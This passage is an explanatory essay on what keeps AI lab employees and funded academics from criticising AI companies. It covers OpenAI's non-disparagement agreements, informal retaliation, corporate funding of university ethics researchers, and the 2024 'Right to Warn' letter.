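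OpenAI retreated within a week. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a statement reproduced by NBC Los Angeles. Under a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee, so the exception probably covered some people who had negotiated their own terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release applied to a majority of past employees.

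Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents containing the threat carried his signature and those of other senior executives. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov made the statement in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then he worked at Anthropic, so he had a competitor's interest in the matter.

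OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements make its early reputation hard to interpret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, estimates that more than 500 former employees may have signed one. The company had used them since at least 2017, although the threat to former employees' shares came later, because the original nonprofit had no shares to give. Several people on the post's list had moved to jobs in AI policy or safety testing, where others would be likely to ask what they thought of OpenAI. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly reported being released from their agreements.

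The post invited everyone who was free to criticise OpenAI to say so, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. One person explained why this could fail. OpenAI had released him from the ban on criticism but not, as he read it, from the promise to keep the agreement secret. He couldn't announce his release without revealing the agreement, so he kept quiet until OpenAI gave him permission.

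### Confidentiality and access

But the exit agreements may not have been the main reason for silence. A former OpenAI employee who had signed one and later worked at METR wrote in reply to the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed, and a lawyer later advised them that the agreement was probably unenforceable. Yet they and many other researchers had felt able to criticise labs honestly only to a few people they trusted.

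Three main reasons were given for researchers' reluctance to criticize labs publicly. Confidentiality agreements prevent people from using what they saw inside, which is usually their most informative evidence. Labs can also punish critics informally, such as by losing interest in joint research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. And many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. These pressures would be harder for OpenAI to remove than a clause in a contract.

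Informal punishment is hard to prove. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had written a memo criticizing the company's security and had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. This is only his account, and companies also dismiss people for ordinary reasons. But a dismissal like this can make colleagues more careful even if no one proves it was punishment.

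The METR employee liked an idea of Christiano's that would protect critics without making them famous. A lab would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause at a given level of capability, and let employees anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that everyone could read alongside the statement.

### Company money at universities

Academics have more freedom to criticise the labs, but many have taken the companies' money. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched the published CVs and websites of 267 research professors in the computer science departments of four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) for grants or awards from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to any financial tie, such as a company-funded PhD, a consulting job or a past internship. They looked separately at the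 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between 2015 and April 2020.

| | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors whose CVs didn't show whether they had direct funding. Of all 49 professors with an ethics paper, 19 (39%) were known to have it, and the true share could be as high as 71%. By the same method, 48 of 83 professors who worked on any kind of AI had direct funding, which is also 58%, so companies seem to have funded ethics researchers at about the same rate as other AI researchers.

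Abdalla and Abdalla measured financial ties but not their effects, since they didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. They also said they couldn't prove that the companies meant to influence anyone. They used research from other fields, especially on tobacco, to argue that money biases researchers even when nobody intends it. They acknowledged that the comparison with tobacco was imperfect and that the four elite universities they studied don't represent all of academia. Google has made the same argument about funding, questioning a group's critical research because the group received money from Oracle, a rival.

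If a grant can bias a professor, a salary and shares can presumably bias an employee more. But professors who avoid the companies altogether will find critical work harder, because it often requires access to systems that the companies protect as trade secrets. Abdalla and Abdalla thought governments should force the companies to give independent academics access. Without such a law, most of the people who know a system best will have some reason to stay on good terms with its owner.

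### Employees who spoke out

Some insiders have criticised their employers anyway. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the usual whistleblower protections were inadequate because these cover illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

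They asked the companies to stop banning criticism about risk and punishing critics through their shares. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted employees to be free to raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. If there was no adequate anonymous process, or it had failed, they wanted employees to be able to publish confidential information about risks without retaliation.

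The signatures are evidence of how much a job restricts speech. Six of the eight signatories who had left leading labs gave their names, including Hilton, Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler. Of the five who still worked at a lab, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name and the four OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Thirteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is what one would expect if current employees were worried about their jobs.

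The letter describes no specific incident at any company. On the day it appeared, however, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with the then-unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell whether confidentiality kept other examples out of the letter or the signatories had few to give. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that most of OpenAI's staff seemed content at the time. Their contentment could be another sign of co-option, but they could equally have looked at the same facts and disagreed with the people who left.

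Staff have also been frank in less formal settings. After the DeepMind team published its tally, a reader asked whether its researchers could block dangerous projects. A team member answered publicly that they could make recommendations but could not shut a project down, and that they hoped to have an effect by building relationships with decision-makers.

When OpenAI's safety researchers started a blog about alignment, they wrote in the opening post that OpenAI researched how to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself or its successors more capable. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong was dismayed. He had assumed that a safety team's job included working out whether anyone could do this safely, and arguing strongly against it if not. One of the researchers replied that if it couldn't be done safely, "we should not do it at all", and the team added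 a link to the post to make this clear.

Another OpenAI safety researcher then explained why the team wouldn't try to settle the matter first. They thought it best to study the path OpenAI was already on, try to fix problems as they appeared, and present the evidence if the fixes weren't working. They admitted that this was riskier than first establishing that the whole endeavour was safe, but thought it more practical. This is a serious argument, and people outside the labs have made similar ones. But it also lets OpenAI carry on for now, so either an independent researcher or a co-opted one could have made it.

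In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, over 80 times as many as in 2024. But the companies endorsed the letter, so employees could sign it without opposing their employer. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many would sign a criticism that was unwelcome to their employer.
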